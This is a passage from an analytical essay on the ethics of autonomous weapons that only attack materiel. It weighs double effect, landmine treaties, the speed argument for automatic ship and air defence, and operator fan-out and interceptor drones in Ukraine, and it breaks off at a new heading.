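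The moral version of Canning's defence is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under this doctrine, an act with good and bad effects can be permissible if it meets four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the bad. The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One destroys a munitions factory, knowing that some nearby civilians will die. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. The doctrine may permit the factory raid, but it forbids the attack on morale.

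A simple test for intention is whether the plan would have failed if the victim had survived. If a shot shatters the rifle and the soldier walks away, a plan to destroy rifles has succeeded. So if the soldier dies, the death is foreseen but not intended by this test, as Canning's argument requires.

But the test is too generous. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a group trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in the entrance. The group has dynamite, and might claim to intend only to blow him out of the way and merely foresee that he will die. Hardly anyone would accept the excuse, because the two events are too close together. Blowing up a rifle that a man is pressing against his shoulder looks much the same. A tank is sometimes different, because a hit on its engine can stop it without killing the crew.

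The rifle is also a relatively unimportant target. An AK-47 is cheap, and an army can replace it the same day. Destroying one rifle is a poor reason for an attack that is certain to kill the soldier carrying it. The attack makes military sense mainly because it removes the soldier, and if that is part of the justification, his death is not a side effect.

The relevant intentions are those of the people who design the machine and send it out, and a line of code cannot determine them. A commander who chooses the rifle setting because it kills riflemen without waiting for approval intends to kill them, whatever target the software specifies.

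In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer added a demanding condition to the doctrine. He argued that soldiers must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. He was writing about harm to civilians, but the condition suits Canning's machine well, because losing a robot costs only money. A robot that approaches, gives a warning and waits would come much closer to meeting it than one that shoots at the rifle from half a mile away.

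An even simpler objection to attacking rifles is that in many places herders and guards carry them too, sometimes the same models that soldiers use. The machine can't identify a rifle as a military objective without determining who is holding it. Canning restricted the machine to weapons largely so that it wouldn't have to distinguish fighters from civilians, but with rifles it still would.

### Weapons that can be destroyed without killing anyone

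The best reply is to narrow the rule. A machine acting alone could attack a weapon only if it could destroy or disable the weapon without being expected to kill anyone. Missiles, most drones, uncrewed boats and unattended guns could still be attacked if nobody nearby was in danger. A radar would qualify if its operators were far enough from the antenna. A rifle in someone's hands would not, and a tank would qualify only if the machine could disable it without killing the crew.

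The Register could imagine robots using non-lethal weapons to drive troops away from tanks, artillery and ships, then blowing up the abandoned equipment. It doubted that this would work as well for rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. The Red Cross has proposed limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would still include crewed tanks.

The narrower rule answers the rifle objection but has serious drawbacks. The machine would have to establish that nobody was present, which can be harder than recognising the weapon. A tank with its hatches closed looks much the same with or without a crew. The enemy could also protect a gun by posting a soldier next to it, which is normal practice and, unlike using civilians as shields, legal.

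The narrower rule would also weaken Canning's precedents. Neither CAPTOR nor the Tomahawk anti-ship missile would satisfy it, because both were designed to attack vessels with crews. Most of a conventional army's heavy weapons also have crews, and an operator would have to decide on each attack unless the machine could disable the weapon safely. Much of the staffing problem Canning wanted to solve would therefore remain. The rule would be more useful against an enemy who relied heavily on drones and uncrewed boats.

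### The comparison with landmines

Canning took the different treatment of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines as support for attacking the bow and not the archer. The treaties partly support him. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 prohibits mines designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person. It does not cover mines designed to be set off by vehicles, even those with a device that sets them off when somebody tries to move them. However, the United States never joined the convention, and five European countries that border Russia have recently left it.

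A 1996 protocol to the UN convention on conventional weapons also covers both types of mine. It prohibits their indiscriminate use and requires the parties to record where they lay mines and to deal with them after the fighting. Governments spent several years discussing stricter rules for anti-vehicle mines but failed to agree in 2006, the year of Canning's briefing. There was less public debate about these mines, as he said, but not everyone considered them harmless.

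The record of harm to civilians gives less support to his comparison. Anti-personnel mines have killed and maimed farmers, children and returning refugees long after wars ended. Anti-vehicle mines explode less often, but one can kill many passengers on a bus. They have also hit tractors and aid trucks, and even a suspected mine can close a road and keep food or medical help from reaching a village. Casualty records don't always identify the type of mine, so exact comparisons are difficult.

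Canning later explained, with Dabringer, that an anti-personnel mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child. But an ordinary pressure-operated anti-tank mine reacts to weight, so a loaded bus can set it off as well as a tank. Such a mine targets objects in general, whereas Canning wanted machines to attack only weapons.

Coffin also points out that a mine has one response to one stimulus, so the ethical questions concern the people who lay it. An autonomous weapon has more scope to choose, which he considers a reason for stricter limits. The same capability could support Canning's argument if better sensors allowed the weapon to let the bus pass and stop the tank. The weapon could also switch itself off after a few hours, so that it would not remain dangerous for decades as mines do. Both improvements would protect civilians whether the intended target was a thing or a person, but a machine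 without them could follow the materiel-only rule exactly and still blow up the bus.

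## The argument from speed

The usual reason for letting a machine shoot at incoming weapons, such as missiles, without human approval is that some arrive before a person can decide what to do. If they get through, people on the ship or base may die, so the defenders have to let the machine fire.

Many governments have accepted this argument for their own defences. In their *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries whose defences have a supervised automatic mode for attacks that come too quickly for a human response. Even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act on it (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019). A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 150 metres in that time, and a ship can usually tolerate that delay. Working out what the object is and whether to shoot it takes longer, but a crew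 can do some of that work before the missile appears.

### What crews decide beforehand

With Phalanx, the main decision beforehand is whether to turn on the automatic mode. Horowitz (2016) writes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that the operator of this kind of gun normally selects each missile or aircraft and fires at it. If too many arrive for him to handle, he switches to the automatic mode, and the computer selects the targets and fires. He can still stop the gun with an override switch.

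Aegis lets a crew decide much more in advance. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes four settings. In Manual, people carry out the whole engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution, and in Auto SM it works out more, but both settings still require a person to act before anything fires. Only Auto-Special fires by itself at whatever meets its criteria, unless somebody stops it. The crew can also mix the settings, for example by requiring a person's approval for shots at aircraft while allowing Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may give less warning.

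The Navy calls these rules "doctrine". Officers and senior sailors start writing them months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew disables the weapons with a key-operated switch and tests the rules to see whether anything in the area would make the ship fire in peacetime. Captain Galluch, a former destroyer commander, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as he had it tested and ready. He grouped the rules for a saturation attack so that one button would activate them all.

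Galluch's team demonstrated the settings in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds of an officer turning the key, and he turned it back as soon as they had gone. In a final demonstration, the crew destroyed its own missile in flight. Galluch thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles, but that a watch of ten or twelve people might miss something if cruise missiles came from several directions while they were also fighting patrol boats and controlling aircraft.

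Patriot offers a cruder choice between two modes. Hawley (2017) describes them in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on Army air defences. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator has few other ways to influence the engagement. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode at all. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because engaging a ballistic missile was too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each step.

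After Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, the Air Force required its own specific approval for every shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

Automatic fire therefore moves the human decision to an earlier time, and it matters who makes it. An Aegis captain approves rules for the waters he is about to enter, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 relied on rules that designers had written years before. Hawley concluded that people are very poor at watching an automatic system for hours and then intervening correctly in the one minute when it matters, which limits the protection a stop button offers.

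### How many seconds a ship has

Missiles that fly just above the waves are hard to see early because the earth curves away beneath the radar beam. The distance at which a ship can first see one depends on the height of both the antenna and the missile. With heights in metres, the radar horizon in kilometres is about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height).

For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 kilometres. The rest of the example rests on illustrative assumptions and does not describe any real ship:

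- The radar detects the missile as soon as it comes over the horizon, and the missile flies straight at the ship at a constant speed.
- Tracking takes 20 seconds, and an interception takes 40 seconds from the order to fire.
- One officer approves each shot separately once the tracking is complete, and needs 5 seconds each time.
- The ship can carry out several interceptions at once.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
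|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Tracking and interception | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Time left for approvals | 32 seconds | None |
| Approvals of 5 seconds each | 6 | 0 |

Even slow missiles can saturate a defence in which a person must approve each shot. The officer has plenty of time to deal with one, but if ten arrive together, he can approve only six shots, and the other four missiles get through unless a last-ditch gun like Phalanx stops them.

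On these assumptions, removing the officer doesn't save the ship from the faster missile, because the machine needs 60 seconds and has only 31. Removing a single five-second approval saves the ship only from missiles flying at between about 425 and 460 metres a second. Slower missiles leave enough time for the approval, and faster ones hit the ship even without it.

A quicker defence would change this. If tracking took 10 seconds and interception 18, the ship could stop the faster missile with about 3 seconds to spare, but waiting 5 seconds for approval would make it too late. The argument from speed is therefore strongest when the defence is only just fast enough, or when many missiles arrive at once.

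A navy can also give the officer more time. By the same formula, a radar aircraft at 3,000 metres would detect the missile from about 235 kilometres. If the ship could use that information, it would have about 13 minutes at the slower speed and more than 4 at the faster. The officer could also approve a whole group of shots with one order, which is roughly what Galluch's single button does.

### The Red Sea and after

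The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began firing missiles and drones at shipping in late 2023, and US warships have shot down many of them. In a February 2024 television report, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer USS Mason said his ship could detect an anti-ship ballistic missile one to two minutes before it arrived, which gave him 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do.

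Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS Carney gave a similar figure, as Nieberg (2024) reports in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*. He said the whole process took between 9 and 20 seconds. In that time the crew had to establish whether the missile was inbound and within range of their weapons, and check that nobody was on deck. Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times during its deployment.

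These accounts confirm that time was very short. But both captains were describing decisions that people did make, which counts against the claim that people can't make them. The accounts also suggest that five seconds per approval is optimistic. At 15 seconds each, the officer in the worked example would have time for two decisions against the slower missiles instead of six.

It isn't clear how much the crews relied on automatic modes. Robertson declined to give specifics about the weapons he used. He said he needed complete confidence in his officers and in the systems for making sure "the ship is protecting itself", a phrase that could refer to Auto-Special or just to good equipment. Smith's account doesn't include the Aegis setting either.

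The clearest candidate for automatic fire is the destroyer USS Gravely's interception of an anti-ship cruise missile on 30 January 2024. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region, announced the interception but did not say which weapon the ship used or in what mode. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a senior defence official confirmed the ship had used Phalanx but would not explain why longer-range weapons hadn't stopped the missile first. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, citing CNN, adds that American destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more.

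*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the speed of a typical Houthi cruise missile as about 1,100 kilometres an hour, close to the 300 metres a second in the worked example. At that speed, a missile would take about 42 seconds to reach the ship from eight miles away and about six seconds from one nautical mile. Six seconds leaves hardly any time for discussion, so the gun may well have been in automatic mode. The distance alone doesn't establish this, though, because the crew could have approved the shot while the missile was further out.

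Drones put a different kind of pressure on a crew because they are slow but hard to identify. A drone flying at 50 metres a second and 100 metres above the sea would take about 20 minutes to reach the ship after crossing the radar horizon, and the crew would spend that time working out what it is. In Ziezulewicz (2025), *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, a serving officer says that a missile coming out of Yemen is easy to recognise, but that drones "just act like airplanes". A former destroyer commander describes sailors selecting a radar contact, checking it, then checking again, which becomes very hard when fifteen friendly aircraft are also in the sky. An automatic mode would shorten the time taken to fire, but it wouldn't settle whether the contact was a drone or an American jet, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet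 in December 2024.

The attacks also came at very different rates. On one day in October 2023, Carney faced 19 threats. On 26 December, USS Laboon and carrier aircraft shot down 17 drones and missiles over ten hours. That is an average of one every 35 minutes, although several may have arrived close together. A crew could reasonably want Auto-Special when several threats arrive together and human approval for the rest of the day.

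*The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article from the Dahlgren centre, describes Aegis operators as still choosing the weapon while the computer calculates when to fire and where to intercept. Even if a system has an automatic mode, its crew may not have used it in a particular battle. When Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, for example, Patriot crews faced the kind of target for which Hawley considers the semi-automatic mode inadequate. This makes it plausible that they used automatic fire, but doesn't confirm it.

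### From stopping missiles to hunting launchers

Canning's machines would search a battlefield for weapons. The argument from speed supports using them only if waiting for a person to decide would also be disastrous there.

Human approval normally isn't too slow for an attack on a parked military vehicle, which will probably still be there after an officer spends five minutes looking at the picture. A gun that is shelling a town is more urgent, since people may die every minute it keeps firing. But a person who needs 15 seconds to approve an attack on it adds little to the time it takes to find the gun and get a weapon there. Urgency measured in minutes is a poor reason to leave that person out, though it is a good reason to give him a clear picture and the authority to act quickly.

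Supporters of early attack can reasonably reply that the best way to deal with a saturation attack is to prevent it, since ships don't have to intercept a missile destroyed on its launcher. Ships carry a limited number of interceptors and cannot easily replace them during a battle. If the defenders in the worked example destroyed four of the ten missiles on the ground, the officer would have time to approve a shot at each of the remaining six.

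The US Navy followed this reasoning in the Red Sea. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* reports that aircraft from the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower regularly struck Houthi launch sites, starting on 11 January 2024. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper justified the strikes as self-defence, saying "we're targeting those platforms that are targeting us". Shephard Media's *Houthis intensify attacks against vessels in the Red Sea* reports that coalition strikes also destroyed boats, drones and seven radars.

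Cooper said the strikes were reducing Houthi capability every day, but the attacks continued, and Gravely's narrow escape came nearly three weeks after the strikes on launch sites began. Fabey reports in *CENTCOM official notes US naval freedom of navigation in Red Sea* that Cooper told senators in June 2025 that the Navy had freedom of navigation there. By then both sides were observing a ceasefire that followed a long American bombing campaign. The bombing may have helped bring about the ceasefire, but the order of events alone doesn't prove this.

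Even if early strikes work well, they don't have to be autonomous. The reply is a reason to attack the launcher before it fires, whether a person or a machine selects it. Successful early strikes would also partly undermine the case for automatic defence, because the officer would have more time for each missile if fewer were in the air.

The Red Sea campaign suggests a way to gain time without hunting for launchers. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez said that missile attacks would follow five or ten minutes after his ships detected a Houthi surveillance drone. The crews concluded that the Houthis were using the drones to refine their aim. Shooting down the drone, which has no crew to endanger, might spoil the attack, and five minutes is long enough for an officer to decide whether to fire.

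A better version of the reply concerns launchers that hide after firing. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which was never fielded, was meant to attack them. If a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, then after about eleven minutes it could be anywhere in a circle of 62 square miles, the area the weapon could search at its full range. A commander who waits longer may therefore lose the target.

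Still, most of that time goes to reaching and searching the area. Once the weapon had found a launcher, it could have sent a picture to an operator, who would have needed seconds to respond. Work acknowledges that a data link could have addressed the concern about long searches, but says it would have added cost and created new vulnerabilities. If those are the reasons for leaving the operator out, the argument is about money and communications and has little to do with speed.

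A few offensive targets can be attacked only for seconds. An air-defence radar may transmit briefly and then shut down, so a weapon that waits for approval could lose the signal. Israel's radar-hunting Harpy is useful against such targets, but Horowitz points out that it will attack a radar on top of a school as readily as one on a military base. Acting faster leaves less time to notice the school. When a crew defends a ship in open water, there are no schools nearby, and a missile's flight towards the ship is strong evidence that the missile is hostile.

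The Army has already learned that an automatic mode designed for one job can work badly in another. An engineer told Hawley that Patriot's makers had adapted its automatic firing logic from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where almost any risk seemed acceptable. Patriot worked in lower, more crowded skies, where it was much easier to mistake one object for another. Going from defending a ship to searching a countryside for weapons would be an even bigger change, because the machine would encounter farm vehicles and civilian traffic as well as aircraft.

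The argument from speed also doesn't justify limiting automatic fire to objects. A piloted jet can attack as quickly as a missile, and a sniper with his finger on the trigger leaves even less time to respond. Anyone who accepted automatic fire only because people react slowly would have to consider using it against the sniper too. Canning justified the materiel-only rule separately, by appealing to the law and the value of sparing lives.

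### The mine and the anti-ship Tomahawk

Of Canning's five precedents, Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot fit the argument from speed, because all three defend against weapons in flight.

The CAPTOR anti-submarine mine needed to act alone because communication was difficult, not because its targets were fast. A submarine moving at 10 knots takes more than three minutes to cover a kilometre, so an officer listening to the mine's sonar would have had time to think. But seawater blocks most radio signals, which made it hard to consult an officer from deep water. Work explains that the military developed autonomous weapons partly for places where people cannot operate, and the deep sea is one such place.

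The argument from speed fits the anti-ship Tomahawk even less well. The missile had to search for its target because it took so long to arrive. During a half-hour flight, a ship travelling at 30 knots could move 15 nautical miles.

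## The argument from numbers, cost and jammed links

Canning's practical argument for removing the operator was that assigning a person to every armed machine would make large numbers of them unaffordable. The war between Russia and Ukraine has since severely tested this claim. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, even though a typical strike by either side takes three to six people to hit one target with one small drone. Each drone needs a pilot, and the strike also needs someone to watch the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the explosive, and a commander to order the attack.

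Large forces of human-operated robots are therefore possible, at least when the machines are cheap and the country is fighting for its survival. A weaker version of Canning's premise still holds: trained operators are scarce, and an army can run out of them before it runs out of drones. Supporters of autonomous weapons now add that an enemy can jam the radio link between operator and machine, so even a well-staffed force may lose control of its drones.

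### How many machines one person can run

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can operate at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is roughly how long a person then needs to spend on it. The formula is

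fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

If a machine can work alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, fan-out is 4 ÷ 1 + 1, or five. The operator spends a minute on each machine in turn, and after the fifth, the first needs attention again. A force of 100 such machines needs 20 operators, or 60 to run around the clock in three shifts.

A longer neglect time raises the figure, but Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer could lengthen it just by making the robot slower. They also expect each interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what all of them are doing.

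The formula also assumes ideal conditions, in which machines ask for help one at a time, the operator responds at once, and he is never idle while a machine needs him (Nehme and Cummings, 2007, *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*). In the example, the operator is busy every minute of his shift. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping to that limit would cut the number of machines per operator from five to 3.5 and raise the number of operators from 20 to 29.

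The problem is worse when many machines need a decision at the same moment. If all five find a possible target at once, the operator doesn't reach the last one for four minutes. In that time, a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres, and one flying at 600 covers 40. An enemy who launches a saturation attack creates this kind of queue on purpose.

Cummings and Mitchell measured such delays with 12 volunteers, who each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. Most had military or flying experience, but none had operated drones in service. Waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds. Waits averaged 264 seconds when the volunteer hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed help.

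Adding the waits to the formula reduced the number of aircraft that one person could manage by 36% to 67%. The smallest reduction came with a version in which the computer armed and fired by itself unless the volunteer vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Only three people tried each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. If each machine in the worked example waited even one minute on average, the formula would give 4 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 3 machines per operator, and 100 machines would need 34 people.

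Later field trials were more encouraging. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied exercises at US Army urban training sites in which one commander ran a swarm of 100 robots. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the missions succeeded. IEEE Spectrum reports that in one difficult experiment lasting several days, the controllers were overloaded only 3% of the time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for this work. Directing a swarm through a mission is easier than judging each of its possible targets, and the overloaded 3% could be when most of the shooting happens.

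The number of robots one operator can control also depends on trust. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate the number people achieve, because they don't separate how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who checks too early wastes the time that the robot's autonomy has saved.

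### What it costs to stop a drone

The best recent evidence on numbers comes from Ukraine's defence against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia now builds itself. *Race for the skies* (2026), from the Polish-based outlet Defence24, puts Russian launches at about 2,800 in 2023 and more than 41,500 in the first seven months of 2026. Ukraine stops many of them with interceptor drones, small aircraft that ram a Shahed or explode beside it. Russia has responded with faster, jet-powered models. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) reports the cost of stopping a jet-powered model, using figures from Ukrainian volunteer Serhii Sternenko's foundation.

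| Item | Cost | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One interceptor drone | $1,000 to $2,000 | Defence24 |
| One ordinary Shahed | About $20,000 to $50,000 | Commonly quoted outside estimates |
| Stopping one jet-powered Shahed | $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon | Sternenko's foundation, which argues for cheap interceptors |

Against an ordinary Shahed, the defender can miss several times and still spend less than the attacker. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) describes Ukrainians sending two interceptors after one drone. If each interceptor costs $2,000 and half of the pairs succeed, a kill costs $8,000 on average. That figure leaves out the radar, the crew's pay and interceptors lost in training.

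The upper end of the range for jet drones explains why other countries are interested. Livingstone (2026) reports in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* that the United States and its allies asked Ukraine for help after using up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days. An expensive missile can still be worth firing if the drone would otherwise hit a power station or a block of flats, but no country can do this thousands of times a month.

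These savings come from replacing a missile with a cheap drone, and a drone flown by an operator saves just as much. They are good evidence for using interceptor drones but very little evidence for removing the operator.

Cheap interceptor drones may also become more expensive as their targets get faster. Outlook India's *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine's Air-Defence Gap*, citing Reuters and Ukrainian military data, reports that Russian launches of jet drones rose from about 450 in June 2026 to 2,850 in August. In a Ukrainian test in July, some new interceptors became hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometres an hour, and others crashed. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a Ukrainian member of parliament, said in NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) that designing a fast enough interceptor was possible, but mass-producing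 it cheaply was much harder.

### How many get through

Ukraine's interception rate rose, fell when jet drones arrived, and then recovered. The overall rate was 80.2% in December 2025 and 90% in March 2026, an increase the Ukrainian Defence Ministry credited to new and improved systems (Kossov, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, 2026). The rate against jet drones was only about 55% in September (UNN, *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"*, 2026).

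Ukraine's General Staff then reported 66% for October, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). For the week of 22 to 28 November, it claimed to have shot down 871 of 1,126 jet drones (77%) and 91% of all other drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that the remaining 255 jet drones were not shot down.

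The Ukrainian government supplied nearly all these figures while fighting the war. It has reason to make the rate look high to reassure its own people, but also to make it look low so that allies send more missiles. The totals include cheap decoys as well as armed drones. They also combine the results of fighter aircraft, missiles, guns, jamming and interceptors, so they don't give a success rate for interceptors alone.

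They also don't show that autonomy caused the recovery. Defence24 thinks Ukraine probably reorganised its interceptor units, but notes that Ukraine hasn't disclosed how it improved.

### Who picks the target

Moskalenko (2026), an analyst at the Ukrainian foundation Come Back Alive, describes in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* how crews intercept an ordinary Shahed. A radar team spots it, and an interceptor crew launches a drone towards it. The operator must then find the Shahed through the interceptor's camera, close in from behind, and ram it or set off the explosive nearby. Radar can guide the operator to the right area but can't make the final identification, so fog or low cloud can prevent an interception even when the radar is working perfectly.

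People also choose the targets for the machine guns around Kyiv. *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) describes a three-soldier group with a gun on a truck, a targeting system and thermal cameras. Their command post tells them a drone's direction, height and distance, and they may fire only within a set sector, to avoid endangering civilians and friendly aircraft. One soldier says he has five seconds to hit the target. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster drones can cut such a group's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

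A window of only six seconds is a strong argument for automatic guns. The head of Brave1, Ukraine's state defence-technology cluster, says in UA.News' *Ukraine is using seven types of interceptor drones against Shahed jet drones* that it has funded work on turrets as well as interceptors and missiles. But support for developers is not evidence that a turret has chosen its own targets in combat.

Automation has gone furthest in the last part of the flight. CSIS describes target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine. UNN's *What to use to shoot down jet-powered drones* reports that WIY Drones, which makes the SPYS interceptor, has worked on software for meeting a target head-on and claims that the interceptor can hit one flying at 600 kilometres an hour. If the interceptor is flying at 450, they close at about 290 metres a second and cover the last kilometre in less than four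 seconds. A human pilot would struggle to steer accurately in that time, but could have chosen the target minutes earlier.

24 Канал's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* ("Ukrainian interceptor drones already shoot down Shaheds autonomously", June 2026) goes further, and reports that a Brave1 member has automated 95% of the process from launch to destruction. This would save labour, but somebody may still have picked the target before launch, and the remaining 5% could be the decision to attack.

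It is also unclear how autonomous the interceptors bought by other countries are. Business Standard's *Power arcade* (2026) mentions a French order for Blaze, which its Latvian maker calls an autonomous interceptor, and American contracts for DroneHunter, which uses AI and radar to find small drones and catches them in nets. Makers benefit from calling their products "autonomous", and may use the word for a drone that only homes in on its target by itself.

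### When the link fails

An operator flies a drone by watching its video and sending commands back over a radio link. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver cannot pick out the signal. CSIS calls the link a "tether" and says that hills, distance and the curve of the earth can also cut it. Most drones that lose the link crash or drift off course.

A link can fail even when nobody is jamming it. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that problems with the American satellite service threatened Ukraine's progress against jet drones. According to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026), the BBC asked President Zelensky who had decided to restrict Starlink in the occupied territories. He replied that technically it was SpaceX, which runs the service, but that politically he didn't know.

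Designers can get round jamming in several ways, most of which leave the choice of target with a person. A drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect. It can navigate by comparing the ground with a stored map. It can also let the operator mark a target on the screen and then follow the image by itself. This last method works well against jamming because a jammer on or near the target has its strongest effect in the final stretch of the flight, when the operator may already have seen the target. The US directive would class such a drone as semi-autonomous.

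Jamming is an argument for autonomous selection only if the link fails before anyone has seen the target. This could happen to a drone searching for a mobile rocket launcher far behind enemy lines. Its owners could program it to turn back, attack a fixed position chosen before launch, or keep searching and attack any launcher it recognises. The third option may save lives if the launcher is about to fire, but it leaves the drone without human help in a place where its owners know least about the civilians nearby.

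When the radio link fails, the operator also can no longer supervise the weapon or stop it. Anyone who relies on supervision as a safeguard therefore has to decide in advance what the weapon may do without it, for example by limiting where it may operate, how long it may fly and what it may attack.

### What removing the operator would save

Critics object that one person in charge of many machines may approve attacks without judging them. If 100 machines each require one decision every five minutes, a single supervisor has three seconds for each. That is hardly enough time to look at a picture, even though the supervisor would formally remain in the loop. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, would make this worse.

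Pressure from above could add to it. In November 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). His memo covers official requests rather than individual shots, but officials who must record every refusal have a reason to approve requests.

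This objection counts against giving one person too many machines, but supporters of autonomy can also use it. They can argue that a meaningless approval adds delay without adding judgement, so it would be more honest to drop the approval and test the machine properly. That is a fair reply where good tests exist, but otherwise it is better to give each person fewer machines.

Fan-out also overstates the savings in staff because it counts only the people controlling the machines. In a four-person strike crew like the one CSIS describes, replacing the pilot with software removes only one person. People still have to transport and charge the drones, load the explosives and repair the radar. Defence24 reports that Ukraine is training more interceptor crews even as it adds automation.

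The enemy can buy cheap machines too. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports Zelensky's claim that Russian internal documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. Attackers may also find it easier than defenders to do without operators, since a Shahed can fly to the coordinates of a power station without selecting a target itself, while the defender has to find a moving object in a crowded sky. Supporters answer that Russia will develop autonomous weapons whatever others do. If they are right, autonomy would help a country keep up but would not give it a lasting advantage.

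Automatic homing offers much of the saving without these risks. Suppose that an interceptor flies for ten minutes and its operator needs one minute to look at the picture and choose the target. If he has to fly it all the way, he can run only one at a time. If software flies it for the other nine minutes, he can run ten (a fan-out of 9 ÷ 1 + 1) and still choose every target. The limits on fan-out would reduce this to perhaps five or six, still a large improvement.

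The Ukrainian evidence supports this kind of automation well. It gives much weaker support to machines that select targets themselves, because people still choose the targets in the crews that Moskalenko and the Kyiv Independent describe. The best case for going further is a wave of jet drones that leaves each gun crew six seconds. In that case, a commander could clear friendly aircraft from a sector and let the guns fire at any fast drone that enters it, much as an Aegis captain does with Auto-Special. Canning's machines would lack that safeguard, because a commander cannot clear farmers and their vehicles from the countryside.

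## The moral argument for disarming instead of killing

Canning's argument for sparing the enemy is separate from the reasons for letting a machine fire without approval, which are speed, numbers and jammed radio links. Canning argued that a war should end in a lasting peace, and that killing more people than victory requires makes such a peace harder to reach. Destroying a weapon often removes the threat, and a machine can take the risk of disarming somebody because it has no life to lose. An army that has such machines should therefore use them to destroy the weapon and spare the person.

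### Sparing people whom the law lets an army kill

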